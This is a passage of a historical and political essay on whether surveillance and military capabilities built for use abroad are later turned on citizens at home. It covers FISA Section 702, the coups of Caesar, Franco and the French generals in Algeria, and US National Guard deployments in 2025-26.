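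The surveillance has continued because, under the 2008 law, court orders issued before the expiry stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court approved another year in March, so the orders last until 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still hand over messages, and the rules on searching still apply. After that, agencies will generally need an individual order based on probable cause to collect a foreigner's messages from an American company. They are very unlikely to get 350,000 such orders a year. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to consider drafting an executive order to fill the gap.

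In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority took over. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan and asked for a warrant requirement. The question was still open in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

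Congress was also debating without the March court ruling, which reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals or records the law requires. Those filters sound much like the tool the FBI had switched off a year earlier. The government should have released the ruling by 13 September but had not done so by late October, and two Democratic senators accused it of breaking the law, according to *Senators* (2026). EPIC has sued to obtain the ruling.

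### Which limits have lasted

Limits on purpose have the worst record. The CIA's charter did not prevent CHAOS, and FISA's purpose test lasted 23 years before Congress weakened it. The permitted purposes of Section 702 have also expanded. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and in April 2025 the FISA court approved collection for that purpose after rejecting the government's first application. This may be a sensible use, since the drug trade kills many Americans, but it also shows that function creep can happen with a vote and a court order at every step. Purpose limits are weak partly because the officials they bind describe their own purpose. The ban on searches meant only to find evidence of a crime has held up better so far. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, noted that the FBI had reported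 no improper searches of this kind since the 2024 law, but that law is still new.

Limits on searching have done more measurable good, especially when the FBI built them into its software. They are also easy to loosen, because most of them operate inside the FBI. After the 2024 law, the bureau let only lawyers approve searches for Americans. Its leaders later considered letting other supervisors approve some of these searches. They told the Justice Department's inspector general's office that they had decided against it for now but might reconsider. An agency can also break these limits without anyone outside knowing, as the uncounted filter searches showed.

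Limits on collection have lasted best. Since 1978, the law has required the government to get an individual court order to target an American inside the country. The clearest large-scale breach, Bush's secret programme, ended within six years. In 2015 Congress also stopped the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and has not reversed that decision. Analysts cannot search messages that the agency never obtained. Breaking a collection limit is also harder to hide, because it usually requires help from a telephone or internet company, whose lawyers may refuse or employees may reveal the breach. In 2006 a retired AT&T technician revealed that the NSA had a secret room in one of the company's buildings in San Francisco.

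Lawmakers can keep a limit on collection and still allow far more of it. They kept the ban on targeting Americans under Section 702, but the number of foreign targets grew by more than 70 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and any messages those targets exchange with Americans can be collected too. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress in January that the 2024 law had greatly widened the range of American companies the government can compel to help. Limits on interception also do not cover the personal records that agencies buy from data brokers.

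## Return of the armed forces themselves

An army cannot arrive in secret, but unlike a file or a phone tracker, its soldiers can surround a parliament and arrest its members. Forces with combat experience abroad moved against their own governments in Rome in 49 BC, in Spain in 1936 and in France in 1958 and 1961, with very different results.

### Caesar's legions from Gaul

Julius Caesar took up his command in Gaul in 58 BC with four legions, and by 50 BC he had about ten. He had raised several of them on his own authority and paid for some himself. The state had no regular pension for soldiers, so they relied on their general for plunder and for a grant of land when they left the army. The biographer Suetonius reports that Caesar also doubled their pay. By 50 BC his men had good reason to think their future depended on his.

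Rome had rules to prevent this. A governor could command troops only in his own province, and he lost his power of command if he crossed the *pomerium*, the sacred boundary of the city. Armed soldiers could enter Rome only for a triumph, the parade that celebrated a victory. Caesar's enemies in the Senate wanted him to give up his army and come home as a private citizen, whom they could prosecute. Instead, in January 49 BC, he led one legion of roughly 5,000 men across the Rubicon, the river that separated his province from Italy.

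Caesar's opponents nominally had more soldiers, but the best legions of their general, Pompey, were in Spain. Pompey didn't trust the two legions nearest to Rome, because they had served under Caesar until the year before. He abandoned the city within days and left Italy in March. Caesar became dictator, and after four years of civil war he had no serious rival left.

Because the ban on troops had left Rome without a garrison, it protected the city only while generals obeyed it. Sulla had already broken it in 88 BC, when he marched on Rome with an army meant for a war in Asia. All but one of his senior officers reportedly refused to go with him, but the soldiers went. In 49 BC Caesar's most senior lieutenant, Labienus, changed sides, but the rank and file again stayed with their general.

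Long commands far from the capital, and soldiers who depended on their general for their retirement, probably explain the loss of the Roman Republic better than conquest alone. Madison wrote that the liberties of Rome "proved the final victim to her military triumphs", but Rome had been winning foreign wars for centuries before it lost its republic.

### Franco's Army of Africa

In 1936, Spain's mainland army consisted largely of poorly trained conscripts. Spain's best troops were in the Army of Africa, which held the Spanish protectorate in northern Morocco and had fought a brutal colonial war there in the 1920s. Its core was the Foreign Legion, a force of professional volunteers, and the *Regulares*, Moroccan soldiers under Spanish officers. Francisco Franco became a general at 33, one of many officers who won fast promotion in this war. Many of these officers came to despise the politicians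 in Madrid.

An elected government was the first to use these troops against Spaniards in Spain. When miners in the northern region of Asturias rebelled in October 1934, ministers doubted that conscripts would fire on Spanish workers, so they sent the Legion and the *Regulares*. Franco helped direct the campaign from the war ministry. The troops crushed the revolt in about two weeks, with much killing and looting.

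In July 1936 a group of Spanish generals rose against a new left-wing government, starting in Morocco. On the mainland the coup failed in Madrid, Barcelona and several other large cities, where armed workers and loyal police fought back. The Army of Africa could not cross from Morocco to help at first, because sailors had overpowered officers who favoured the coup and kept most of the fleet for the government. For a few weeks the navy, a kind of force Madison had thought harmless to liberty, protected an elected government from its own army.

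Hitler and Mussolini then sent transport aircraft, which carried more than 13,000 soldiers to southern Spain by October. The troops marched north, massacred prisoners and civilians at Badajoz, and reached the edge of Madrid in early November. The city held out until March 1939, when Franco won the civil war. He ruled as dictator until his death in 1975.

This is strong evidence that returned capabilities can help a small group take power. The coup had stalled, and without the colonial troops it might well have failed. But it would also have been in serious trouble without German and Italian planes, and the long war that followed needed far more men than Morocco could supply. The Moroccan soldiers, like Prussia's foreign recruits, had no ties to the towns they were sent against.

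### Algiers in 1958 and 1961

France regarded Algeria as part of its own territory, and from 1954 its army fought an independence movement there. Many officers had already lost a war in Indochina and blamed the politicians for it. They had developed a theory of counterinsurgency in which the decisive struggle was for control of the population, which made politics part of a soldier's job. In January 1957 the government gave paratroopers police powers in Algiers, and they broke the rebel network there, partly through widespread torture. By 1958 these officers therefore also had practical experience of running a city.

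On 13 May 1958 a crowd of European settlers, who feared that a new government in Paris would negotiate, stormed the government building in Algiers. General Jacques Massu, who had commanded the paratroopers in 1957, took charge of a "committee of public safety". His superior, Raoul Salan, soon called for Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader, to return to power. On 24 May paratroopers from Algeria took Corsica without a fight, and officers planned Operation Resurrection, which would land more of them near Paris.

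They never had to carry it out. Ministers could not count on the police or the army in mainland France to resist, and the prime minister resigned on 28 May. Parliament voted de Gaulle into office on 1 June by 329 votes to 224, then gave him authority to write a new constitution. About four in five voters in mainland France approved it that September. How much de Gaulle knew and encouraged is still disputed. The army's threat changed the government but did not produce a dictatorship. De Gaulle faced courts, newspapers and opposition parties throughout, and he resigned in 1969 after losing a referendum.

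The officers had expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. He moved towards independence instead, and after three-quarters of voters backed him in January 1961, some of the officers tried again. On the night of 21 April, a parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion seized Algiers for a group of retired generals led by Maurice Challe, who had recently commanded all French forces in Algeria. Salan joined them two days later. Paris again prepared for paratroopers to land, and the prime minister asked citizens to go to the airfields and reason with any who did.

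Challe had elite professional units on his side, but most of the more than 400,000 French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. On the evening of Sunday 23 April, many of them heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding every French citizen, "and above all every soldier", to carry out the generals' orders. Over the next two days conscripts refused to leave their barracks, disabled vehicles and radio equipment, and told their officers that they would obey only the government in Paris. At the Blida air base they took control. Without drivers, clerks, signallers and mechanics, the generals could not supply the regiments that supported them, let alone govern a country. Challe surrendered on 26 April.

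The conscripts had help in defeating the coup. The commander in Oran refused to join it, the navy stayed loyal, and aircrews flew many of the transport planes to France, out of the generals' reach. Many career officers waited to see who would win. But the conscripts' refusals made it clear to these officers who was winning, and probably shortened the affair by days or weeks. The conscripts also had personal reasons to refuse, since most were eager to go home and had little wish to risk prison for a cause that French voters had rejected.

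Much the same army had conscripts during the crisis of 1958, and they did not stop the generals. The government never openly broke with the generals that year. It gave Salan civil powers in Algiers on the first night, hoping to keep him loyal, so a private who wanted to obey Paris had no reason to disobey Salan. In 1961, de Gaulle gave a clear order that reached the ranks directly. Conscription seems to have helped only once soldiers knew which orders were lawful, and it would not have helped at all if the generals could have acted without soldiers, as AI may one day allow.

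### Do foreign threats strengthen civilian control?

Michael Desch, an American political scientist, argues in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) that a serious foreign threat tends to strengthen civilian control of the army, though these cases could suggest otherwise. He measures control by whose wishes prevail when civilian leaders and soldiers disagree. In his account, a foreign threat tends to bring civilians who know about defence into office, unite them, and keep the army's attention on the enemy abroad. A serious domestic threat divides the politicians and draws soldiers into policing and politics. He therefore expects control to be firmest in a country with a dangerous foreign enemy and peace at home, and weakest in a country with a serious threat at home and none abroad.

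Desch compares cases that include the United States and the Soviet Union during and after the Cold War, and the military regimes of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. The South American cases fit his argument well. The Argentine army that seized power in 1976 had fought no major foreign war for a century, and its officers saw their main enemy as left-wing subversion at home. These cases also show that soldiers can take over without bringing home capabilities built for foreign enemies.

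When external and internal threats are both high or both low, Desch's theory is less definite, and he looks at what the army thinks it is for. This helps explain the French case. The Soviet Union threatened France from the east, but officers in Algeria had a doctrine that the enemy lived among the population and that politicians in Paris might be helping him unwittingly. They regarded Algeria as part of France, so serving overseas did not turn their attention away from domestic politics. Caesar and Franco also fit the theory better than they first appear to. Both had fought abroad, but neither Rome in 49 BC nor Spain in 1936 faced an invasion that might have united its politicians.

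Douglas Gibler, another American political scientist, found that threats from neighbours are bad for democracy. He is an exception among scholars of democratic decline, who have said little about war, as Evangelista (2025) observes in *It Can Happen Here*. Gibler focuses on threats to territory because a neighbour needs soldiers on the ground to annex part of a country. The threatened government raises a large army to stop them. Frightened voters and opposition parties rally to the leader, who uses their support to remove limits on executive power. Madison made a similar argument to the Constitutional Convention in 1787.

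In *Bordering on Peace* (2007), Gibler tested part of this argument on pairs of countries between 1946 and 1999, using a standard record of international disputes in which at least one state threatened, displayed or used force. Dictators may start disputes, so comparing disputes with dictatorships would not show which caused the other. He therefore also used features of the border that help predict whether two states will fight over it, such as whether an ethnic group lives on both sides and whether the same colonial power once ruled both. Pairs with more stable borders were more likely to consist of two democracies. Once he accounted for the borders, two democracies were no more peaceful than other pairs. He concluded that settled borders help to produce both peace and democracy, whereas most scholars had credited democracy with the peace.

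His later work examined domestic politics. In *Outside-In* (2010), he found that under territorial threat, opposition parties moved closer to the government and fewer institutions could still block its decisions. *The Territorial Peace* (2012) linked such threats to larger armies. With Jaroslav Tir, he also found that countries which had settled a border by peacefully transferring land were more likely to become democratic afterwards. This is useful evidence that settled borders come before democracy, though a government willing to give up land peacefully may already be becoming more liberal. There are also exceptions, such as South Korea, which became a democracy in 1987 with a hostile army massed on its border.

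Gibler and Desch can both be right, because Desch asks whether soldiers obey civilian leaders, while Gibler asks whether anyone can check those leaders. Stalin's army obeyed him, especially after he had many of its senior officers shot, but nobody could check his power. A foreign threat may therefore make a coup by generals less likely while making it easier for a leader already in office to seize unlawful power, which is called a self-coup. An obedient army adds to the danger of a self-coup. They also consider different kinds of threat. The Soviet Union was a grave danger to the United States but could not invade it by land and occupy its territory, so Gibler's argument applies to the American case less directly than Desch's does.

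### Votes, money and criminal law

England wrote its rules in response to King James II, who had built up an army in peacetime. After his overthrow, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Parliament then authorised military discipline through Mutiny Acts that usually lasted only a year. If one lapsed, officers would lose their power to court-martial soldiers who deserted or disobeyed. In the *Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention* of June 1788, George Mason said that without the yearly act, officers would have no more authority than their men and the army would fall apart. Parliament now passes a full Armed Forces Act every five years and votes to continue it in each of the years between.

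The American two-year limit on army funding, by contrast, is part of the Constitution. Critics in 1788 complained that it was weaker than Britain's yearly vote. Madison replied that the British legislature had chosen its one-year term and could lengthen it, whereas Congress could not exceed two years. He was right about the law, but the British custom has lasted more than three centuries, so in practice the difference has been small. Neither rule would hinder a president or prime minister whose party controls the legislature. Congress has never used the two-year limit to disband the army, and government lawyers have long read it as not covering weapons contracts.

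Madison put more faith in the militia, the part-time citizen soldiers of the states. He told the Virginians that the best protection against a standing army was to make one unnecessary by letting the national government call out the militia. Patrick Henry objected that if the people were safe under such a system, it was because of "the virtues of the men in government". Another delegate, Green Clay, feared that using the militia to enforce the law would lead to military government. Madison thought it preposterous to suppose that Congress would needlessly drag the militia across the continent.

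The main American restriction on using soldiers as police, the Posse Comitatus Act, came ninety years later, in 1878. White Southern politicians helped to pass it because they wanted to stop federal troops from protecting Black voters. The act makes it a crime to use the army, and now the other armed services, to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Offenders face up to two years in prison, but prosecutors have hardly ever used the act. It doesn't apply to the National Guard, the modern militia, while a state governor commands it.

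The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that let the president use troops against rebellions and some other kinds of disorder. A governor may ask for troops, as California's did during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. A president may also send them against a governor's wishes, as Dwight Eisenhower did in 1957 so that Black students could enter a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. A complete ban on troops would have left those students without protection from the mob. But the act's wording is loose enough to cover much less serious cases, including some in which people obstruct federal law.

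Legal experts disagree about how loose the Insurrection Act's limits are. Goitein's *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (2022) calls the law vague but "not a blank check". Braver and Desai's *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (2026) argues that its drafting history puts substantial limits on the president. A court might agree, but a president doesn't have to wait for a ruling before acting. McCord's *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (2026) proposes replacing the existing laws with a single statute that sets enforceable limits and provides for judicial review.

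### American troops in American cities

President Trump tested these rules in June 2025, when protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles. He put 4,000 members of the California National Guard under federal command over the governor's objections and sent 700 marines. Instead of the Insurrection Act, he used a lesser-known law that lets a president take over a state's Guard in three situations: a foreign invasion or the danger of one, a rebellion or the danger of one, or an inability to enforce federal law "with the regular forces".

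The marines are the clearest example of the boomerang here, because they are a force for foreign wars. The Guard has always had a domestic role, though many of its members served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Trump himself linked foreign and domestic uses of the military that September, when he told hundreds of generals and admirals that American cities should be "training grounds for our military" and said the country faced an invasion from within that was no different from a foreign enemy. According to Evangelista, the officers listened in silence.

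A judge ruled against the president within days, but the troops stayed for months. California sued the day after the Guard arrived, and on 12 June the court held that the takeover did not satisfy the law, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that ruling on hold and deferred heavily to the president's judgement. In September the trial judge, Charles Breyer, found that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. On 22 October the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its own decision (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2025). In December Breyer ordered the return of the roughly 300 Guard members still under federal control, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025).

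By then the administration had moved some of the California Guard members to Oregon, where a judge had blocked it from taking over Oregon's own Guard. It also sent Texas Guard members to Illinois. These deployments were very close to what Madison had considered preposterous.

In the most important ruling, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the Illinois deployment go ahead while the case continued. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the regular military, so the president could not call up the Guard on this ground merely because civilian agents were struggling. He would first need legal authority to use the regular military for the job. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that this could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. On 31 December Trump announced a withdrawal from Chicago, Portland and Los Angeles, and the troops had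 left by the end of January.

The Ninth Circuit ruled on the original Los Angeles order on 23 October 2026, sixteen months after Trump gave it. A divided panel upheld the injunction and found that he had violated the separation of powers (Law360, *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). The judges did not consider his claim of a rebellion "a colorable assessment within a 'range of honest judgment'" (quoted by the governor's office in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). The governor's office also says the Supreme Court had held the Illinois takeover illegal, which slightly overstates an interim decision. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the judgment has little immediate effect but establishes that courts can review such orders and owe the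 president only limited deference.

The courts constrained the president, and he complied, but this took months, whereas the generals' coup of 1961 lasted less than five days. Courts can end an unlawful deployment that the government is prepared to defend before them, but they would be much less use against one meant to shut them down. No deployment of that kind happened in 2025 or 2026, and the congressional elections of November 2026 were held and went against the president's party.

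Money did not stop the deployments either. The Congressional Budget Office put their cost at $496 million for June to December 2025, which is large for a city but tiny beside a defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars. The effect on the troops may do more to limit deployments. *A Year Later* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) describes a report warning that using soldiers as police leads to escalation and to disillusionment in the ranks. Even so, the administration has looked for wider uses. In a memo, the Department of Homeland Security explored having Guard troops serve as immigration officers, on a legal theory that no court has tested (Tubman, 2026, *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement*).

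The longest-running deployment is in Washington, D.C., where American law gives the president more freedom to use troops than in any state, because the city has no governor and he commands its Guard. Rome, by contrast, kept soldiers out of its capital above all other places. Troops arrived in Washington in August 2025 on what Trump called a crime-fighting mission, although crime was already falling. Their number peaked at about 5,000 in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). They have patrolled neighbourhoods, supported arrests and picked up litter.

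Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November 2025 that the president could protect federal property in Washington but could not use the National Guard for general crime control as he saw fit, or bring in troops from other states for that purpose. Three appeals judges put her order on hold in December because they thought the president might have a "unique power" over the Guard in the capital. An appeals panel heard the case on 14 October 2026, as Barlow (2026) reported in *Appeals court weighs President Trump’s power to deploy National Guard in DC*. Margaret Hu, a law professor, told the Associated Press that the deployment's lack of an end point could undermine the argument that the president was responding to an emergency. The troops can stay while the case is pending, and the administration has extended their mission to January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

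## How far the pattern holds

Historians have documented many cases in which a capability built for use abroad was later used at home, but some writers go further and treat this as the normal outcome. *The Imperial Boomerang*, Connor Woodman's essay for the left-wing publisher Verso, describes colonies as laboratories where empires, under few moral or legal limits, tested methods of repression that then spread back to the imperial country. All its examples are methods that did return, so they can't show how often that happens.

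### The tools that stayed abroad

Historians have little reason to write about methods that police at home never adopted, but possible examples are easy to find. In the early 1950s, British officials in Malaya moved around half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages to cut communist rebels off from food and recruits. They later resettled the Kikuyu in Kenya on an even larger scale. In the 1920s, the Royal Air Force bombed Iraqi villages to enforce the government's authority. No British government has resettled or bombed villages in Britain in this way. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Policing the "Slums of the World"* (2016), an interview with Stuart Schrader, American advisers helped foreign police use national identity cards during the Cold War. The United States still has no compulsory national identity card. The Predator drone has been used in the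 United States, but without its missiles.

Suppose a historian has found 12 tools that an empire used first abroad and then at home. The return rate is 12 divided by the number of all the tools it used abroad, including those that never came back (the numbers are invented):

| Came home | Stayed abroad | All tools used abroad | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 50% |
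| 12 | 108 | 120 | 10% |

The historian would write the same book in all three cases.

Even an accurate return rate would not show that foreign use mattered, because police also adopt some tools that no army has used abroad. If they adopted 10 per cent of those tools, a return rate of 10 per cent would suggest that foreign use made no difference. If they adopted only 2 per cent, the same return rate could mean that foreign use made adoption five times as likely.

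Secrecy can make the pattern look weaker than it is. Project SHAMROCK collected Americans' telegrams for thirty years before the public heard of it, so a historian writing in 1970 would not have counted it among the tools used at home. Some of the tools that now seem to have stayed abroad may also have been used at home in secret.

The count also depends on which places are treated as home. Chowdhury's *The "Terrific Boomerang"* treats Northern Ireland as a place where Britain used colonial methods and from which it brought some of them back. Robert Mark, who ran London's police in the 1970s, said that forces there had adopted some tactics that soldiers and police developed in Northern Ireland. Kenneth Newman, who took over in 1982, had served in the Palestine police and then run Northern Ireland's. But Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom. If it counts as home, the government was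 already using a colonial method at home when it began interning suspects there without trial in 1971, since Britain had earlier interned people in Malaya and Kenya.

Some versions of the idea avoid these problems by claiming less. According to Chowdhury, similar ways of classifying people by race lead officials to use comparable methods in the colonies and at home, without violence in one directly causing violence in the other. *Imperial Boomerangs*, by Grabert, Kotzur and Salehi, sorts the literature into three strands, on methods of government, the ways people in imperial countries think of themselves and others, and material things. These versions can help to interpret a particular place, as *Imperial Boomerangs* does with a site in Berlin. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against them, so they can't support a claim about how often capabilities return.

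### Which way the methods travelled

Schrader's *Badges Without Borders* (2019) contains some of the best evidence for the boomerang effect and a serious objection to it. The book is about the American officials who trained and equipped foreign police during the Cold War. From 1962 to 1974 they worked mainly through the Office of Public Safety, which operated in more than 50 countries.

The Office's director, Byron Engle, began his career in Kansas City, where he trained police in marksmanship and riot control. After the Second World War he helped rebuild Japan's police for the American occupation. Japanese officers got American-style uniforms and nightsticks, and handcuffs replaced the rope they had used to tie prisoners. Much of what Engle and his colleagues taught abroad therefore came from American cities.

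Some of it then influenced policing at home. In 1968 Congress created the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA) to give local police money, equipment and expert advice. Schrader argues that the LEAA copied the structure of the Office of Public Safety, and shows that some of the same people were involved in both.

A precedent can make a weapon acceptable in a new place even when the precedent is false. This happened between war and policing in both directions with CS, a tear gas more debilitating than the older CN. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation, American and South Vietnamese forces mostly used CS to disable enemy fighters before killing them with ordinary weapons. When critics objected in 1965 that this was chemical warfare, President Johnson falsely answered that police in the United States already used CS on crowds. Police did start using it later, and officials justified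 this with the largely false claim that it had succeeded at controlling crowds in Vietnam.

In *Roundtable Review 14-8* (Nisa, Agee and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Schrader's book, Richard Nisa compares this traffic to a double helix, with policing at home and counterinsurgency abroad as two strands of one project. *The imperial boomerang*, a 2026 essay on the treatment of Muslims, describes a loop in which methods return from the colonies, governments refine them on Muslim minorities at home, and the methods then go abroad again.

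Schrader's deeper complaint is that talk of a boomerang can make the home country sound liberal and peaceful until foreign practices corrupted it. In *The Imperial History of US Policing*, Schrader told Berger that the methods America exported had grown out of slavery, Jim Crow segregation in the South, the killing of native peoples and the repression of workers. Morefield's *Beyond boomerang* (2020) similarly argues that the usual accounts miss how racist US state power developed together at home and abroad. Sabrina Axster and Ida Danewid's *Countermapping the Carceral Security State* (2025) also rejects the picture of a peaceful home country. Their earlier *Colonial lives of the carceral archipelago* (2021), written with Goldstein and others, connects today's prisons, policing and border controls to older forms of racial and colonial rule.

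Slave patrols are the usual evidence for a domestic origin. The claim that American policing began with them is too simple for the country as a whole, though it is much stronger for Southern cities such as Savannah. *Defining what's at stake*, an article on the health effects of police violence, dates that beginning to the late 1700s, but it also describes Boston's force, from the 1830s, as the first to be publicly funded. Massachusetts had ended slavery half a century earlier. Other writers describe Black or Native Americans as internally colonised, which blurs the line between home and abroad. Most of the American generals in the Philippines had earlier fought Native Americans, whose tribes the Supreme Court had called "domestic dependent nations".

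Defenders of the boomerang effect can accept most of this. Alfred McCoy, quoted in TNI's *Dismantling the Imperial Boomerang*, called the American occupation of the Philippines "mutually transformative". Julian Go's *Policing Empires* doesn't assume that home was peaceful either. As Higate notes, it covers the policing of Irish immigrants in London and New York, and of free and enslaved Black people in America. A method that started at home, went abroad and then returned also still fits the boomerang metaphor.

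The more important question is whether the method changed while it was abroad. Kansas City's police already had handcuffs when Engle took the device to Japan, so Japan does not explain why they used handcuffs afterwards. CS, by contrast, was a gas the police had not been using before they acquired it. Schrader's evidence therefore allows that some methods came back from abroad, but it refutes the idea that police violence in America came mainly from overseas.

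Higate also cites Alison Howell, who argues that policing has always been war-like, so there was never a civilian police to militarise. Her argument may be right about policing in general, but it can't explain why Los Angeles created its SWAT team in the late 1960s rather than the 1940s.

### Would the police have adopted it anyway?

One way to test whether foreign use made a difference is to look for a place that adopted the same tool without first using it abroad. For fingerprinting, Argentina is an unusually clear comparison because it had no overseas colonies. In 1891 Juan Vucetich, a police official there, began filing prints under his own system, and the next year a bloody print helped convict a woman of murdering her two children. London's police already wanted such a system and would probably have found one within a few years without Edward Henry's work in Bengal. Fingerprinting is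 therefore a poor example of foreign use making a difference, although it is one of the best-documented transfers.

Woodman's example of a colonial law brought home has the same weakness. In 1857 officials in colonial Hong Kong began to inspect and confine sex workers, and Parliament introduced a similar system in parts of Britain and Ireland with the Contagious Diseases Act of 1864. But France had been registering and inspecting prostitutes since the start of the century, so Parliament did not need Hong Kong as a model. Parliament repealed the system in 1886 after a long campaign, which shows that a practice brought home can also be ended.

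The comparison is less clear for SWAT. West Germany, which had fought no colonial or foreign war since 1945, created a national police commando unit, GSG 9, within weeks of the attack on Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Los Angeles, too, would probably have set up some kind of heavily armed unit without the Vietnam War, though perhaps later and in a different form. But GSG 9's founder studied Israeli commandos, so the German unit drew partly on experience from another country's conflict.

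In the roundtable, the historian Christopher Agee challenges Schrader's claim that SWAT could not have happened without LEAA money. Agee writes that Los Angeles paid part of the unit's first budget itself, and that the federal contribution came to thousandths of 1 per cent of the police department's total budget. That comparison is a little unfair, since a sum that is trivial for a police department may matter a great deal to a new unit. But evidence from other cities supports Agee's broader point. Federal grants were less than 3 per cent of Philadelphia's police budget even at their peak in the 1970s, and Houston largely resisted federal aid. Schrader accepts that the sums were small, but argues that the advice, organisation and people mattered more.

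Agee also asks why American cities took so long to apply some of the lessons. Schrader traces "broken windows" policing, in which officers crack down on minor disorder in the belief that it leads to serious crime, to the counterinsurgency theory of the 1960s, but American cities mostly adopted it in the 1990s. Agee attributes the delay to the number of officers it needs. Philadelphia's police budget shrank by a quarter in real terms between 1978 and 1994, and police unions there and in Houston blocked plans to move officers from other duties. A 1994 federal law paid for new recruits, but Philadelphia did not change its policing until a local coalition forced it to at the end of the decade.

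Schrader replies that "histories should not confuse its application with its origins". That is fair as intellectual history, but the claim that foreign use makes domestic use more likely is about application, and on Agee's evidence, local budgets and politics largely decided when cities applied the idea. This fits Coyne and Hall's cost argument, because foreign experience may have made the method cheaper to develop, but cities still could not afford to run it.

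The case for a real effect is stronger where the capability was expensive or the war changed the supply. Few police departments would have paid to develop Baltimore's camera plane from nothing. Police departments also received far more surplus military equipment once American troops began to leave Iraq and Afghanistan. For the early twentieth century, Go's 2020 article comes closest to a direct test, because it compares cities statistically as well as describing individual police chiefs. But Go presents feedback from empire as only one of several possible routes to militarised policing.

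### The garrison state that did not arrive

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned of a "garrison state", in which constant fear of war makes specialists in violence the most powerful group in society. The United States did not become one during the Cold War, even though it faced a dangerous enemy for four decades, kept a large army in peacetime for the first time and fought two major wars in Asia. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg set out to explain why in his book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000).

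Friedberg argues that Americans' old distrust of central power, and a constitution that gives opponents many chances to block a proposal, limited what the government could take from society. President Truman wanted military training for all young men, but Congress never put it into effect. Plans for the government to direct industry mostly failed, and private companies took over much of the weapons work that government arsenals had done. Resistance to high taxes and spending helped push President Eisenhower towards nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than a huge army. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output in 1953 to less than 5 per cent in the late 1970s, and the draft ended in 1973.

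These choices also affected what the government could have used against its own people. Like Madison's fleet, a nuclear missile is almost useless for arresting editors or collecting taxes. The army, which could do both, shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960.

But Friedberg mainly looks at money, conscription and control of industry, and a government needs little of these to read telegrams. MINARET and CHAOS both operated in the country he describes. His evidence counts heavily against the prediction that a long foreign danger must produce a militarised society, but much less against the claim that surveillance built for use on foreigners gets used at home.

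There is also evidence against the idea that domestic surveillance necessarily concentrates power. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The Church Committee later exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and Congress passed new limits on them.

The United States may have been unusually well placed to resist becoming a garrison state. No neighbour threatened its territory, and Americans had distrusted central power since long before the Cold War. The Soviet Union, which Friedberg uses as a contrast, subordinated far more of its economy to military demands, though it had been a dictatorship long before the Cold War. But American resistance was not automatic. Eisenhower and many members of Congress opposed parts of the military build-up partly because they feared a garrison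 state, so warnings like Lasswell's may have helped to prevent one.

### How the main cases compare

The table gives each of the main cases a separate grade on each of the three claims that writers on the boomerang effect often conflate. The grades are judgements, and the least certain are those on whether foreign use made a difference.

| Case | Transfer documented? | Foreign use made a difference? | Power became more concentrated? |
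|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer's methods, Philippines to Berkeley | Partly; he left before the main guerrilla phase | Possibly for mobile squads, doubtful for pin maps | No |
| Fingerprint files, Bengal to London | Yes | Probably only by a few years | No |
| CS gas, Vietnam to American cities | Yes | Probably in which gas police used, not whether they used gas | No |
| SWAT, Vietnam to Los Angeles | Yes, for the idea | Perhaps in its form and timing | No |
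| Surplus equipment from Iraq and Afghanistan | Yes | Probably; transfers rose sharply as troops withdrew | No |
| Camera plane, Iraq to Baltimore | Yes | Probably; it was costly to develop | No |
| MINARET | Yes | Probably; the interception system already existed | No, though presidents received reports on critics |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | Yes | Yes; agents searched messages collected from foreign targets | No |
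| Caesar's legions, 49 BC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franco's Army of Africa, 1936 | Yes | Yes, with German and Italian aircraft | Yes |
| French army in Algeria, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Partly; the government fell but checks survived |
| French generals' coup, 1961 | Yes | Yes, it made the attempt possible | No; it failed |
| Marines in Los Angeles, 2025 | Yes | Probably little; the National Guard was already there | No |

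Only armies have a "yes" in the last column. This may reflect the countries as much as the tools, because all the police and surveillance cases come from Britain and the United States, where courts, elections and newspapers kept working. The same interception system might have received a different grade in a country without them.

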